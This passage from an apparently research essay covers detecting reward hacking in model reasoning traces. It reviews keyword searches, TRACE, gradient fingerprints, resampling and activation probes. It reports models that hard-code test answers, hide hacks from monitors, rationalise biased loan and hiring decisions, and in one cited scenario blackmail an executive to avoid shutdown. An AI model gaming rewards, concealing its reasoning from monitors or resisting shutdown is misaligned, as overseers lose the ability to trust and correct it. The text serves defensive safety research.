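Searching the traces for words associated with cheating takes less compute. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, did this throughout training on programming tasks with three known loopholes. In one set of runs, mentions of hacking rose along with hacking itself in Olmo-7B and two GPT-OSS models, but Olmo-32B learned to hack without such mentions in its traces.

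EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and then searched the traces behind its successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Training step | Successful exploits | Traces with no such word | Typical position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the verifier, and the later ones as looking deliberate. With this change, the share of exploits containing a suspicious word rose from 37.5 to 83.3 percent between steps 15 and 44, so a keyword count would have made hacking appear to grow more than twice as fast as it did.

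Codes can catch reward hacking that keywords miss. A model that writes "I'll return those three numbers directly" has described a hack without using any word on the keyword list, but a coder would still mark it as special-casing. To test how much this helps, the auditor could code the EleutherAI traces that have no suspicious words and check whether their networks differ from those of honest attempts.

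### Hacks that are never put into words

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems with a verifier that accepted any negative number as correct. Some models learned to work through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so their traces looked honest apart from that sign.

No text network can detect such a hack. If coders give an honest trace and a hacked one the same codes in the same order, the connection vectors are identical, and so is any score calculated from them. A better codebook or window would not help. People may also leave out their reasons, but a model trained on rewards has no need to include them if the trace earns the same reward without them.

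The same researchers developed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a detector that does not depend on any mention of the hack in the trace. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem, so a hacking model should be able to get the reward after only a small part of its trace. TRACE cuts the trace off at several points, makes the model answer immediately at each one, and records the reward for each answer. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut.

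Here are two invented traces:

| Share of trace kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trace: reward | 0 | 0 | .2 | .4 | 1 | .32 |
| Hacked trace: reward | .8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .96 |

The average approximates the TRACE score, which is the area under a graph of reward against the share of the trace kept. A model that has learned the minus-sign trick gives negative answers even when cut off early, so its score is high even if the full trace looks legitimate. TRACE flags a trace if its score is above the same model's average score before reinforcement learning.

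The researchers labelled hacks by changing the loophole. In one experiment, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number. If a model answered correctly with the real hint but failed when they substituted a wrong one, they counted the response as a hack. They then tested whether TRACE could distinguish these hacks from the same model's responses to problems without a loophole. On mathematics, TRACE's F1 score came close to 1, while a monitor with 72 billion parameters levelled off near .7. On code, where the prompt contained a solution, TRACE stayed at about .6 and a monitor with 32 billion parameters remained below .1.

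Those monitors were Qwen2.5 models, which are far weaker than current models, so the gap may be smaller today. It probably would not disappear, because Yan and Hewitt found that a stronger monitor helps little when the trace contains no evidence.

TRACE also has weaknesses. It can't score a model that writes no trace, as happened with one small model in the coding experiments. It can also flag a capable model that isn't cheating. For example, a good model can write a correct function for the number of days between two dates without reasoning first, so it would earn the full reward at every cut. Comparing the model with its own earlier scores doesn't help if training has made it much better at the task, or has taught it to keep writing after it can already give the answer. And if the model was already hacking before training, the threshold will be too high.

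Text-based methods work better when a hack takes more effort. Wang, Joshi and colleagues varied their hints so that the model had to calculate the leaked answer instead of copying it. The calculation then tended to appear in the trace, and the monitor caught more of the hacks. A co-occurrence audit would likewise be most likely to catch complicated exploits, such as searching a running program's memory for the expected output, because the model probably needs to plan them in writing.

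### Using gradients

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to hacks that aren't apparent in the trace. Its method, Grift, calculates a gradient, which is how the model's weights would have to change to make a given trace more likely in response to a given prompt. It does this for small add-on modules in five layers of the model, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint.

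An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. Someone reads the 16 traces closest to the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. Every other trace then gets a score based on which centre it is closer to. In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for the human reader.

The researchers report a relative improvement of more than 25 percent over earlier detectors. The approximate F1 scores were:

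| Task | Grift | TRACE | Trace monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a leaked solution | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Multiple-choice logic problems | 80% | 60% | 40% |

On mathematics, Grift also detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE reached at most 53 percent and the monitor 43 percent. The logic results are harder to interpret because GPT-5 labelled a response as a hack if the answer was right but the reasoning didn't support it, which could also describe an honest mistake followed by a lucky guess.

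Grift can succeed where a network fails because a gradient depends on the prompt and the model as well as the text. But clustering the mathematics traces by a numerical summary of their wording also worked to some extent, though less well than Grift at most checkpoints. An auditor who wants to show that ENA is useful should run it on these traces and compare the results with the wording clusters, which take far less work to produce.

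The comparison with TRACE and the monitor slightly favours Grift, because only Grift benefits from someone reading examples. Grift also needs access to the model's weights. More seriously for practical use, it became less accurate when more than 90 percent of the traces were hacks, because its clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. Accuracy would probably also fall if hacks were very rare, as they probably are in most deployed models.

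### When hacks are rare

To collect enough shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues had to use prompts that permitted cheating, because only 0.9 percent of 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt contained a shortcut. Gabor and colleagues found that three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers on 0 to 2.1 percent of problems with clear specifications. These rates depend on the model and the task, but 1 percent is a reasonable figure to plan with.

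Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 traces are hacks, and a detector catches 80 percent of hacks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest traces. It flags 80 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 honest traces. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14 percent, are right. The same detector looks much better or worse if the share of hacks changes:

| Share of hacks | Hacks flagged | Honest traces flagged | Flags that are right |
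|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

If 1 percent of traces contained hacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent for half the flags to be correct. A high F1 on a test set with many hacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform in use. AUC does not depend on the share of hacks, but it does not measure how many false alarms an auditor would have to read.

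Comparing average networks fails for a related reason. In trace B, the link between the grader and special-casing has a normalised strength of .69. If 1 percent of a model's traces have a link this strong and the rest lack it, the average strength is .01 × .69, or about .007. A network diagram would show this link as a line too thin to see.

It might not be statistically detectable either. Honest traces will have some links between the grader and special-casing, if only because of coding errors. Suppose the strength of the link has a standard deviation of .2 among honest traces. The difference between the averages of two batches of 1,000 traces would then have a standard error of about .009, which is larger than the effect. With 10,000 traces in each batch, the standard error falls to .003, and the effect is about two and a half times as large. That would pass an ordinary significance test,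 but not one corrected for the 66 links between a dozen codes. For rare hacking, counting the traces with an unusually strong link makes more sense than comparing averages.

### Uses that remain

A detector can save an auditor a lot of reading even if six out of seven of its flags are false. In the example above, 100 traces chosen at random would contain about one hack, while 100 flagged traces would contain about 14. A network score could be useful even if a trace monitor were more accurate overall, as long as the score caught hacks that the monitor missed. Auditors should test the network on the hacks the monitor missed, as well as comparing the average performance of the two.

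The same detector could track a rise in the rate of hacking. If hacks increased from 1 to 3 percent of traces, the number of flags per 10,000 traces would rise from 575 to 725, far more than chance would normally produce if the traces are independent. The auditor could detect this rise without knowing which flags were right. But flags would rise by almost the same amount if the share of hacks stayed at 1 percent and the false-alarm rate went from 5 to 6.5 percent, perhaps because training had changed how the model talks about tests. The auditor would have to read a random sample of flagged traces from each period to find out which had happened.

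*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* already used language model judges on 8,600 real coding transcripts, both to find cases worth studying and to track how often misbehaviour occurs. ENA would have to improve on this, or at least catch different cases, to justify the extra work of coding the traces.

Co-occurrence networks may be more useful for finding patterns that nobody has thought to look for. Gerson and Aditya did something close to this kind of coded audit in a study of agents playing games against a computer opponent. The agents could lose, give up points for a hint, or cheat. A language model labelled each action, and the researchers compared the labels across runs with different outcomes. They found that when OpenAI's o3 cheated, it had often tried to read the opponent's source code earlier in the run. These attempts always failed, so o3 could not have learned how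 to cheat from them.

To test whether the attempt mattered, Gerson and Aditya restarted four runs from just before and just after each action, 20 times each. Cheating was more common when the run included the attempt to read the code. GPT-5 did not show this effect, so a pattern found in one model may not be a warning sign in another. They also did not need a network to find the pattern, because noting which actions had occurred was enough.

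ENA could reveal new combinations of existing codes, but it would miss an exploit that no code describes. Clustering doesn't have this limitation because it doesn't need a codebook. *Hodoscope* (2026) compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary programming tasks with about 26,000 on tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It found separate clusters for changing the tests, adding special cases and storing information between tests to fool the evaluation. An auditor looking for new exploits would probably do better to start with clustering, then write codes for what it finds and use ENA to study how those codes connect with the rest of the reasoning.

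## Whether the trace reflects what the model computed

Clusters, codes and networks can all describe a trace accurately when the trace itself misdescribes how the model reached its answer. This can happen in at least four ways, which affect a network differently. The examples come from the task of counting the days between two dates:

| Failure | Example | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted reason | The model copies the expected numbers because it saw the test file, but never mentions the file | The grader's node has no links, so it is in effect missing |
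| Justification after the choice | The model defends its lookup table as faster | Special-casing links to efficiency, which was only the excuse |
| Step without effect | The model writes that it will check the program, then submits what it would have submitted anyway | A link to verification has no causal weight |
| Unusual wording | The model calls the lookup table a way of organising the code | Coders mark design work instead of special-casing |

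An auditor who reads the finished programs may notice the unusual wording and correct the codebook.

### Omitted reasons

In 2023, before today's reasoning models, Turpin and colleagues showed that models' explanations often omitted factors that had driven their answers. Later studies put hints in the prompts of reasoning models, and according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, the models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones.

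*Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, examined a case in which the true reason for a model's decisions is known. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to write an analysis of a loan application and then approve or reject it, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After about 150 training steps, its decisions matched this rule for 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applicants. It mentioned nationality in 43.9 percent of its responses, barely more than the 42.8 percent before training, mostly while repeating the applicant's details and never as a reason for its decision.

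An auditor with a code for nationality would therefore find that code in many traces, linked to "restates the application". The link would look harmless and would be as common as before the model learned to discriminate.

Traces also omit things when nobody has trained the model to use a bad rule. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models up to 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. They read 222 traces that had led to wrong answers. In 72 percent of these, the model mainly went through consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. The researchers also used gradients to estimate which items influenced some models' answers, and found high scores for items near the end as well as near the beginning. These estimates are approximate, but they suggest that a network of the items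 mentioned in a trace would leave out some that influenced the answer.

### Excuses that affect the answer

The loan model's traces were misleading, but they were still connected to its decisions. The model described one Canadian applicant's $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality to American, the model described the same shortfall as a sign of financial strain and rejected the application.

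*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can influence an answer: through the trace, or through a shortcut that bypasses it. To test which route their model used, the loan researchers took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, and had the model decide again with the same trace. If nationality had worked only through the shortcut, every decision should have flipped, but about 85 percent stayed the same. Nationality mostly worked by changing how the model wrote about the applicant's finances, which then determined the decision, so a trace can determine a decision without mentioning the reason for it.

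This affects how an auditor should group the traces. If the auditor compared approved with rejected applications, shortfalls would be linked to stable employment in the first group and to financial risk in the second, as they might be in a sensible lender's reasoning. But the researchers drew the applicants' other details at random, without regard to nationality, so if the auditor compared Canadians with Americans, their finances would be similar on average and there would be no good reason for the networks to differ. A large difference would reveal the bias even though no trace states it. The auditor has to suspect nationality first, though, and then group the traces by it or change it in matched prompts.

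In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar analysis on job applications, giving Qwen3-8B the same résumé under different names and clustering the sentences in its traces by meaning. For eight résumés, they estimated how much of the difference in interview decisions between a Black woman's name and a white man's name was mediated by the kinds of sentences the model wrote. The average was 77.5 percent, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight. The analysis considered which kinds of sentences appeared but not how they connected, so here too a simple count was informative.

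Macar and colleagues also looked at traces that don't mention a hint the model was given. They told a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and found 40 questions on which this made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then pasted longer and longer portions of it after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning".

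Gradual bias of this kind is hard to detect with a trace monitor that looks for one incriminating sentence. It is less of a problem for a method that compares whole traces, because many small shifts could add up to a measurable difference between networks. Nobody has tested whether ENA would detect it.

### Steps that do not support the answer

People usually can't check the traces of large models automatically. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* avoids this problem by using synthetic word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and the quantities it depends on. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations. A trace was valid if it used only quantities it had already defined, took the right inputs at each step, contained no arithmetic errors and ended with the requested quantity.

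One model learned only from valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5 percent of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, which were harder than any in training, 31.6 percent did (750 of 2,376). In about half of these invalid traces, a reader could spot the errors only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity. A coder would correctly label such a step as a calculation, so the network would look normal.

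The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. For some models, they scrambled the words in the first part of each trace. For another, they swapped each trace for one from an unrelated problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
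| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None (answer only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Always answering zero would score about 15 percent. None of the models with scrambled or swapped traces ever wrote a valid trace. But one bad sentence makes a trace invalid, and with 10 percent scrambling most sentences were intact, so that model's high accuracy is not very surprising. The result with 30 percent scrambling is more interesting. On problems with exactly 15 operations, that model scored 74.9 percent and the model with no trace scored 24.7 percent, so the partly unreadable traces helped.

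The model trained on swapped traces was less accurate than the one that wrote no trace. But each of its training traces was a correct solution to a different problem. If an auditor used general codes such as "defines a quantity" and "calculates", its average network should look almost the same as that of the model trained on valid traces, even though only the latter model's traces help it solve problems.

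These models are tiny and have learned only one kind of puzzle, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial models. The study also measures validity, which is different from faithfulness. A model could write an invalid trace but still compute the answer correctly internally, or write a valid trace that did not affect the answer.

Larger models also write steps that have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated the causal contribution of each step, mainly in mathematics, and found that only a small subset influenced the final prediction. These steps were often interleaved with steps the paper calls decorative, so an ENA window would link the two kinds freely. Careful reading may not separate them either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the important steps could be identified from the text reasonably well in incorrect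 responses, but hardly at all in correct ones. This is a problem when auditing for reward hacking, because a successful hack gets the reward and looks like a correct response.

### Training can change the trace without changing the behaviour

If a developer penalises traces that a monitor flags for hacking during training, the model can keep hacking but stop writing about it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025, as *Do models say what they learn?* recounts. In a network, the link between the grader and special-casing would weaken, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

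The pressure can also come indirectly from a KL penalty, which many training recipes include to discourage the model from writing text that an earlier version of it would have been unlikely to write. If the model can find an exploit without working it out in writing, this penalty can favour traces that keep the earlier version's harmless-looking style while the reward changes the programs. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives further reasons to expect traces to become less informative, including penalties on length, larger models that rely less on written reasoning, and new architectures that don't use it.

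Training for faithfulness may not be enough, because faithfulness can be measured in several ways, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to the others.

### GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures how well an observer can infer a recent frontier model's behaviour from its traces, a property called monitorability. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor, reading Astra's traces and answering questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had hacked a reward. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

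Astra's traces were less informative than Sol's at most trace lengths, for reasons that closely match the failures in the table. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, and more of its traces were empty or nearly empty. On two of the tests, the difference remained even in long traces. A change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which made the influence hard to detect.

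Some traces were also misleadingly worded. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes this gap mainly to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and innocent traces, and partly to Astra's mild euphemisms. It does not treat the euphemisms as evidence of deliberate concealment. An auditor's coders would have a similar problem with the same sentences and would probably resolve it differently for the two models, creating a false difference between the networks.

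Astra did improve on Sol in two tests, where its final answers acknowledged the prompt's influence more often. It would therefore make sense to code the final answer as well as the trace, and to keep the two separate in case they disagree.

### Testing a link by resampling

Resampling measures whether a sentence in a trace affects what comes after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace off just before a sentence and had the model continue from there many times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared their final answers with those of continuations that followed the original sentence. The importance of sentence S is

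importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model answers correctly in 40 of 100 continuations with the sentence and in 70 of 100 without it. The importance is .7 × ln(.7/.4) + .3 × ln(.3/.6), or about .18. A change from 50 to 53 percent would give only about .002.

The researchers applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When they instead forced the model to answer after each sentence, as the TRACE detector does, calculations appeared most important. Both results make sense because a calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but replacing it changes little in the end if the plan already made it inevitable.

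A model may also bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, then measured its effect by comparing traces with and without it. In their scenario, a model finds out that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. Four models sometimes wrote that their survival came first. These sentences stayed away after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of about .001 to .003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A network built from these traces could easily show a strong link between self-preservation and blackmail, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that self-preservation was the motive.

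To test a link between two codes, the auditor can use a version of the measure that Bogdan and colleagues apply to pairs of sentences:

effect(G → S) = P(S appears later | G kept) − P(S appears later | G replaced)

Here G is a sentence about the grader and S is one that special-cases an input. If S follows in 60 percent of continuations with G and 20 percent without it, the effect is .40. If the figures are 60 and 58 percent, the model was almost as likely to special-case the input without G, and the two codes merely occur together.

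This doesn't yet show that the connection affects whether the program is a hack. For that, the auditor would resample at both sentences and compare four conditions. Here are some invented rates of hacking:

| | Special-casing sentence kept | Special-casing sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sentence kept | 60% | 20% |
| Grader sentence replaced | 55% | 15% |

Special-casing raises the rate by 40 points whether or not the model mentions the grader, so the combination adds nothing, and counting the special-casing code would be enough. If the bottom-left figure were 25 percent, special-casing would add 40 points with the grader sentence and only 10 without it, and the extra 30 points would come from the combination. That result would be much better evidence for analysing connections than a thick line in a diagram.

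Replacement sentences should come from the model itself. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4 percent of sentences selected from the model's own continuations. Handwritten edits also changed the final decisions much less, so an auditor relying on them might dismiss a link that matters.

Removing an idea from the whole trace introduces a different bias. Suppose a model that has decided to hack nearly always mentions the grader again. Keeping only the continuations that never mention it would discard most of the hacks, so the grader sentence would seem more influential than it was. This bias is unlikely to undermine the finding about self-preservation, because the measured effect was tiny.

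Resampling every sentence in a trace takes a lot of compute, but testing one link is feasible. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each would mean 14,400 per trace. Testing one sentence in each of 50 traces, with 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that replace it, takes 10,000 in total. For a single trace, the difference between two rates near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only large effects would be clear without averaging across traces.

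Even a large effect doesn't show that the sentence means what it appears to mean. The partly scrambled traces helped their model a great deal, even though no reader could have said what the scrambled part meant.

### Does a marker have to be faithful?

A network could help an auditor find reward hacking even if its links have no causal weight, as long as they regularly accompany hacking, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash that doesn't cause the disease. This is the best reply to the evidence on faithfulness, some of which supports it. In the experiment with the professor's hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had the hint, so a drop in its use could help to reveal an influence that the model doesn't mention.

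A difference of 30 percent between averages may still not help much in judging a single trace. Suppose traces without a hint contain the word 10 times on average and traces with one contain it 7 times, with a standard deviation of 6 in both groups. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen trace with a hint would contain the word fewer times than a randomly chosen trace without one only about 64 percent of the time. The marker would be more useful for comparing two large batches of traces.

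A marker can also be reliable but useless to an auditor if it reveals nothing beyond the answer. Macar and colleagues point out that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a negative decision 99 percent of the time but has almost no effect on it. The sentence just repeats the decision, which the auditor can already see.

The association also has to last, which is the larger difficulty. Reinforcement learning can eliminate a word, as it did with "wait" in *Inherited, Not Invented*, and a detector based on that word would then fail, even if it had worked well before. A penalty on suspicious traces could also eliminate a network link, so a developer who wants to keep a marker should not train against it.

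Prompts can change the association too. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) gave models logic problems with premises that contradict real-world facts. With ordinary prompts, the most influential steps mainly recalled facts or dealt with uncertainty. When the prompt had the model first state that the premises were counterfactual, the most influential steps were planning and calculation. An auditor who learned which links to watch from the first set of traces would watch the wrong ones in the second.

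Models that fail in the same way can also write different traces. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) coded traces from tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1 percent of its traces, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from the source without comment. An audit that looks for a link between the source and misinformation would flag many of Claude's failures but miss most of GPT-4o's.

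The auditor therefore has to revalidate the marker whenever the model, the training or the prompts change. Suppose a network score used to catch 80 percent of hacks. If it still works as well, it should catch about 40 of 50 new hacks, and the chance that it catches 30 or fewer is about 1 in 1,000, so 50 hacks are enough to notice a serious decline. But if 1 percent of attempts are hacks, finding 50 means checking about 5,000 attempts by some other method. The auditor also needs new honest traces to see whether false alarms have become more common.

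An auditor can validate a marker only on tasks where another method can identify hacks. For programming tasks, a secure set of tests can identify most of them, but then the auditor hardly needs the marker. A marker is most valuable on tasks that nobody can check, where the auditor can't revalidate it and has to assume that it works as it did on tasks with known outcomes. Invalid traces rose from 0.5 to 31.6 percent on harder problems, which is a reason to doubt that assumption even when the model has no incentive to conceal anything.

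### When only a summary is available

Some developers show users only a summary of the trace. Chen and colleagues left Grok 4.1 Fast out of their trace analysis because they could obtain only summaries with brief guidelines for the reasoning. An auditor could still code such summaries and build networks from them, but the connection counts would mean something different.

Suppose a full trace has 30 connections between problem analysis and verification and two between the grader and special-casing. After normalization, their strengths are about 1.00 and .07. If a summary mentions each connection once, both have a strength of .71, so the grader connection appears ten times as strong although the model's reasoning was the same. If the summary leaves out the grader as a minor detail, the connection disappears.

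Summarizing also changes the distance between ideas. Two sentences too far apart to fall in the same window in the full trace may be next to each other in the summary. A summary can thus reveal a real connection that the window would have missed, or create a false one between unrelated ideas.

An auditor should never compare one model's summaries with another's full traces. Comparing summaries from two versions of the same model is safer, but only if the developer used the same summarizer for both, which outsiders may not be able to confirm. To estimate how much summarizing distorts a network, the auditor can summarize an open model's full traces, then build one network from the traces and another from the summaries. Comparing the two would show which kinds of link tend to survive, though the developer's own summarizer may behave differently. An auditor who has only summaries cannot resample,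 because there is no original sentence to replace.

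## Comparison with methods that read activations

Resampling can show whether a sentence matters, but it works only on the text. An auditor who has the model's weights can also look at its activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer produces for each token. Activations may carry information that the trace leaves out, such as the effect of nationality in the loan experiment. But they are unlabeled, so the auditor needs a way to interpret them.

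### Three ways to use activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for reward hacking, an auditor would:

1. run the model on tasks with known outcomes and save the activations from one layer at a chosen point in each trace
2. label each saved list of numbers 1 for a hack or 0 for an honest attempt
3. find the weights w and constant b for which p = σ(w·x + b) best matches the labels, where x is the list of numbers and σ converts any number to a probability
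4. test the probe on new problems.

If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about hacking. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model may not use this information.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels for training. It converts the activations x into a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from a:

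a = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = W′a

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in a, so the autoencoder represents each token with a few active entries, called features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. Training doesn't name the features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, and named a feature by showing a language model ten phrases that activated it and ten that didn't.

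An intervention changes the activations while the model runs and observes what happens to the output. In the most common kind, steering, researchers average the activations in two groups of examples and add a multiple of the difference:

v = μ₁ − μ₀, h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, and α sets the strength of the push. The direction v runs between two group averages, like the axis in means rotation, so it also needs testing on new examples.

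### Reading a choice before the trace begins

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes and steering in *Therefore I am. I Think* to test whether reasoning models decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Their two main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to choose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. A probe that read the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUC above .9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its prediction matched that of a probe at the end of the trace more than 80 percent of the time.

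The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. Steering at the strongest setting changed between 11 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was towards or away from a call. A steering direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices.

The traces often justified the new choice. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume set to 100. Steering made the same model call a tool in 62 of 100 cases on one benchmark, and two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of those traces. In 53, the model invented support for the call, and in the other 5 it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. A co-occurrence network of such traces would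 link the user's request to the tool, even though steering caused the call.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five smaller models on yes-or-no questions and found that how well probes could predict an answer before the reasoning began depended on the task. When the question was whether a statement contained an anachronism, the predictions were almost perfect (AUCs of .99 to 1.00). For logical deduction, the AUCs were only .69 to .88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised one model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. It makes sense that an answer is harder to predict in advance if the model needs the trace to work it out.

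These results are good evidence that a trace can rationalise a choice, but weaker evidence that the model had already made the choice. A probe may be detecting a property of the question instead of a decision. If no available tool fits the request, a probe that detects the mismatch will predict that the model won't call one, even if the model has yet to decide. And if a prompt leads to a tool call in 60 of 100 runs, the activations before the trace are the same in all 100. They can encode a tendency to call the tool, but whatever separates the 60 runs from the other 40 must happen later.

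The steering experiments don't settle this either. Esakkiraja and colleagues continued steering while the model wrote its trace, and Cox and colleagues steered only during that time. The changed answers therefore show that the direction affects the choice, but not that it does so before the reasoning starts. A better test would be to steer only at the last token of the prompt.

### A settled answer or the next word?

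Probes that read activations in the middle of a trace have another problem, because the model must also represent the word it is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the next word from the final answer with puzzles in which a model compares several named candidates. They took the activations just before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

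| Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Next name | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The final answer could also be read only at chance accuracy sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but 85.7 percent of the time one token before. Someone who tested only that last position might mistake a signal of the next word for a decision.

This doesn't always happen. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with a different type of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The model, task and probe all changed at once, so they can't tell which caused the difference. The objection is also weaker against probes that read activations before the trace, since a trace usually opens with something like "The user said" rather than the answer.

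In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a trace monitor on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answer near the start of the trace, while the monitor found no answer in the text until much later. They call this performative reasoning and measure it by the difference in how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was .417 on the recall questions and only .012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was .435 and .227, so a considerable gap remained even on the hard questions.

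The monitor had to report whether the trace had indicated an answer, and it could decline to choose one. The comparison therefore measures how much the text revealed, not whether probes or monitors are better at detecting misbehaviour. An auditor could also have missed the result by using the wrong probe, since ordinary linear probes performed near chance. The researchers succeeded with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

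They found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in traces where the probe's estimate of the answer shifted a lot, which supports the use of codes. A code such as Monitor may therefore indicate real uncertainty somewhere in the trace, although the evidence was mixed on whether the words and the shifts occurred at the same moment.

Other models may decide later. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model at several points in its trace and found that the decision formed late. The paper also warns that a probe placed after the trace may simply recover the reason the model has just written down. Agreement between that probe and the text would then not show what the model had represented beforehand.

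### Do links in the text match links inside the model?

ENA assumes that ideas near each other in a trace are connected. Lee and colleagues tested a related assumption, that the edges in their reasoning graphs, which show which steps build on which, match the model's internal processing. For pairs of steps, they blocked QwQ-32B's attention to the earlier step and measured how much this changed the token probabilities in the later one. If the assumption held, the pairs with large effects should have been joined by edges. The effects predicted the edges better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a rule that joined each step to the nearest earlier ones.

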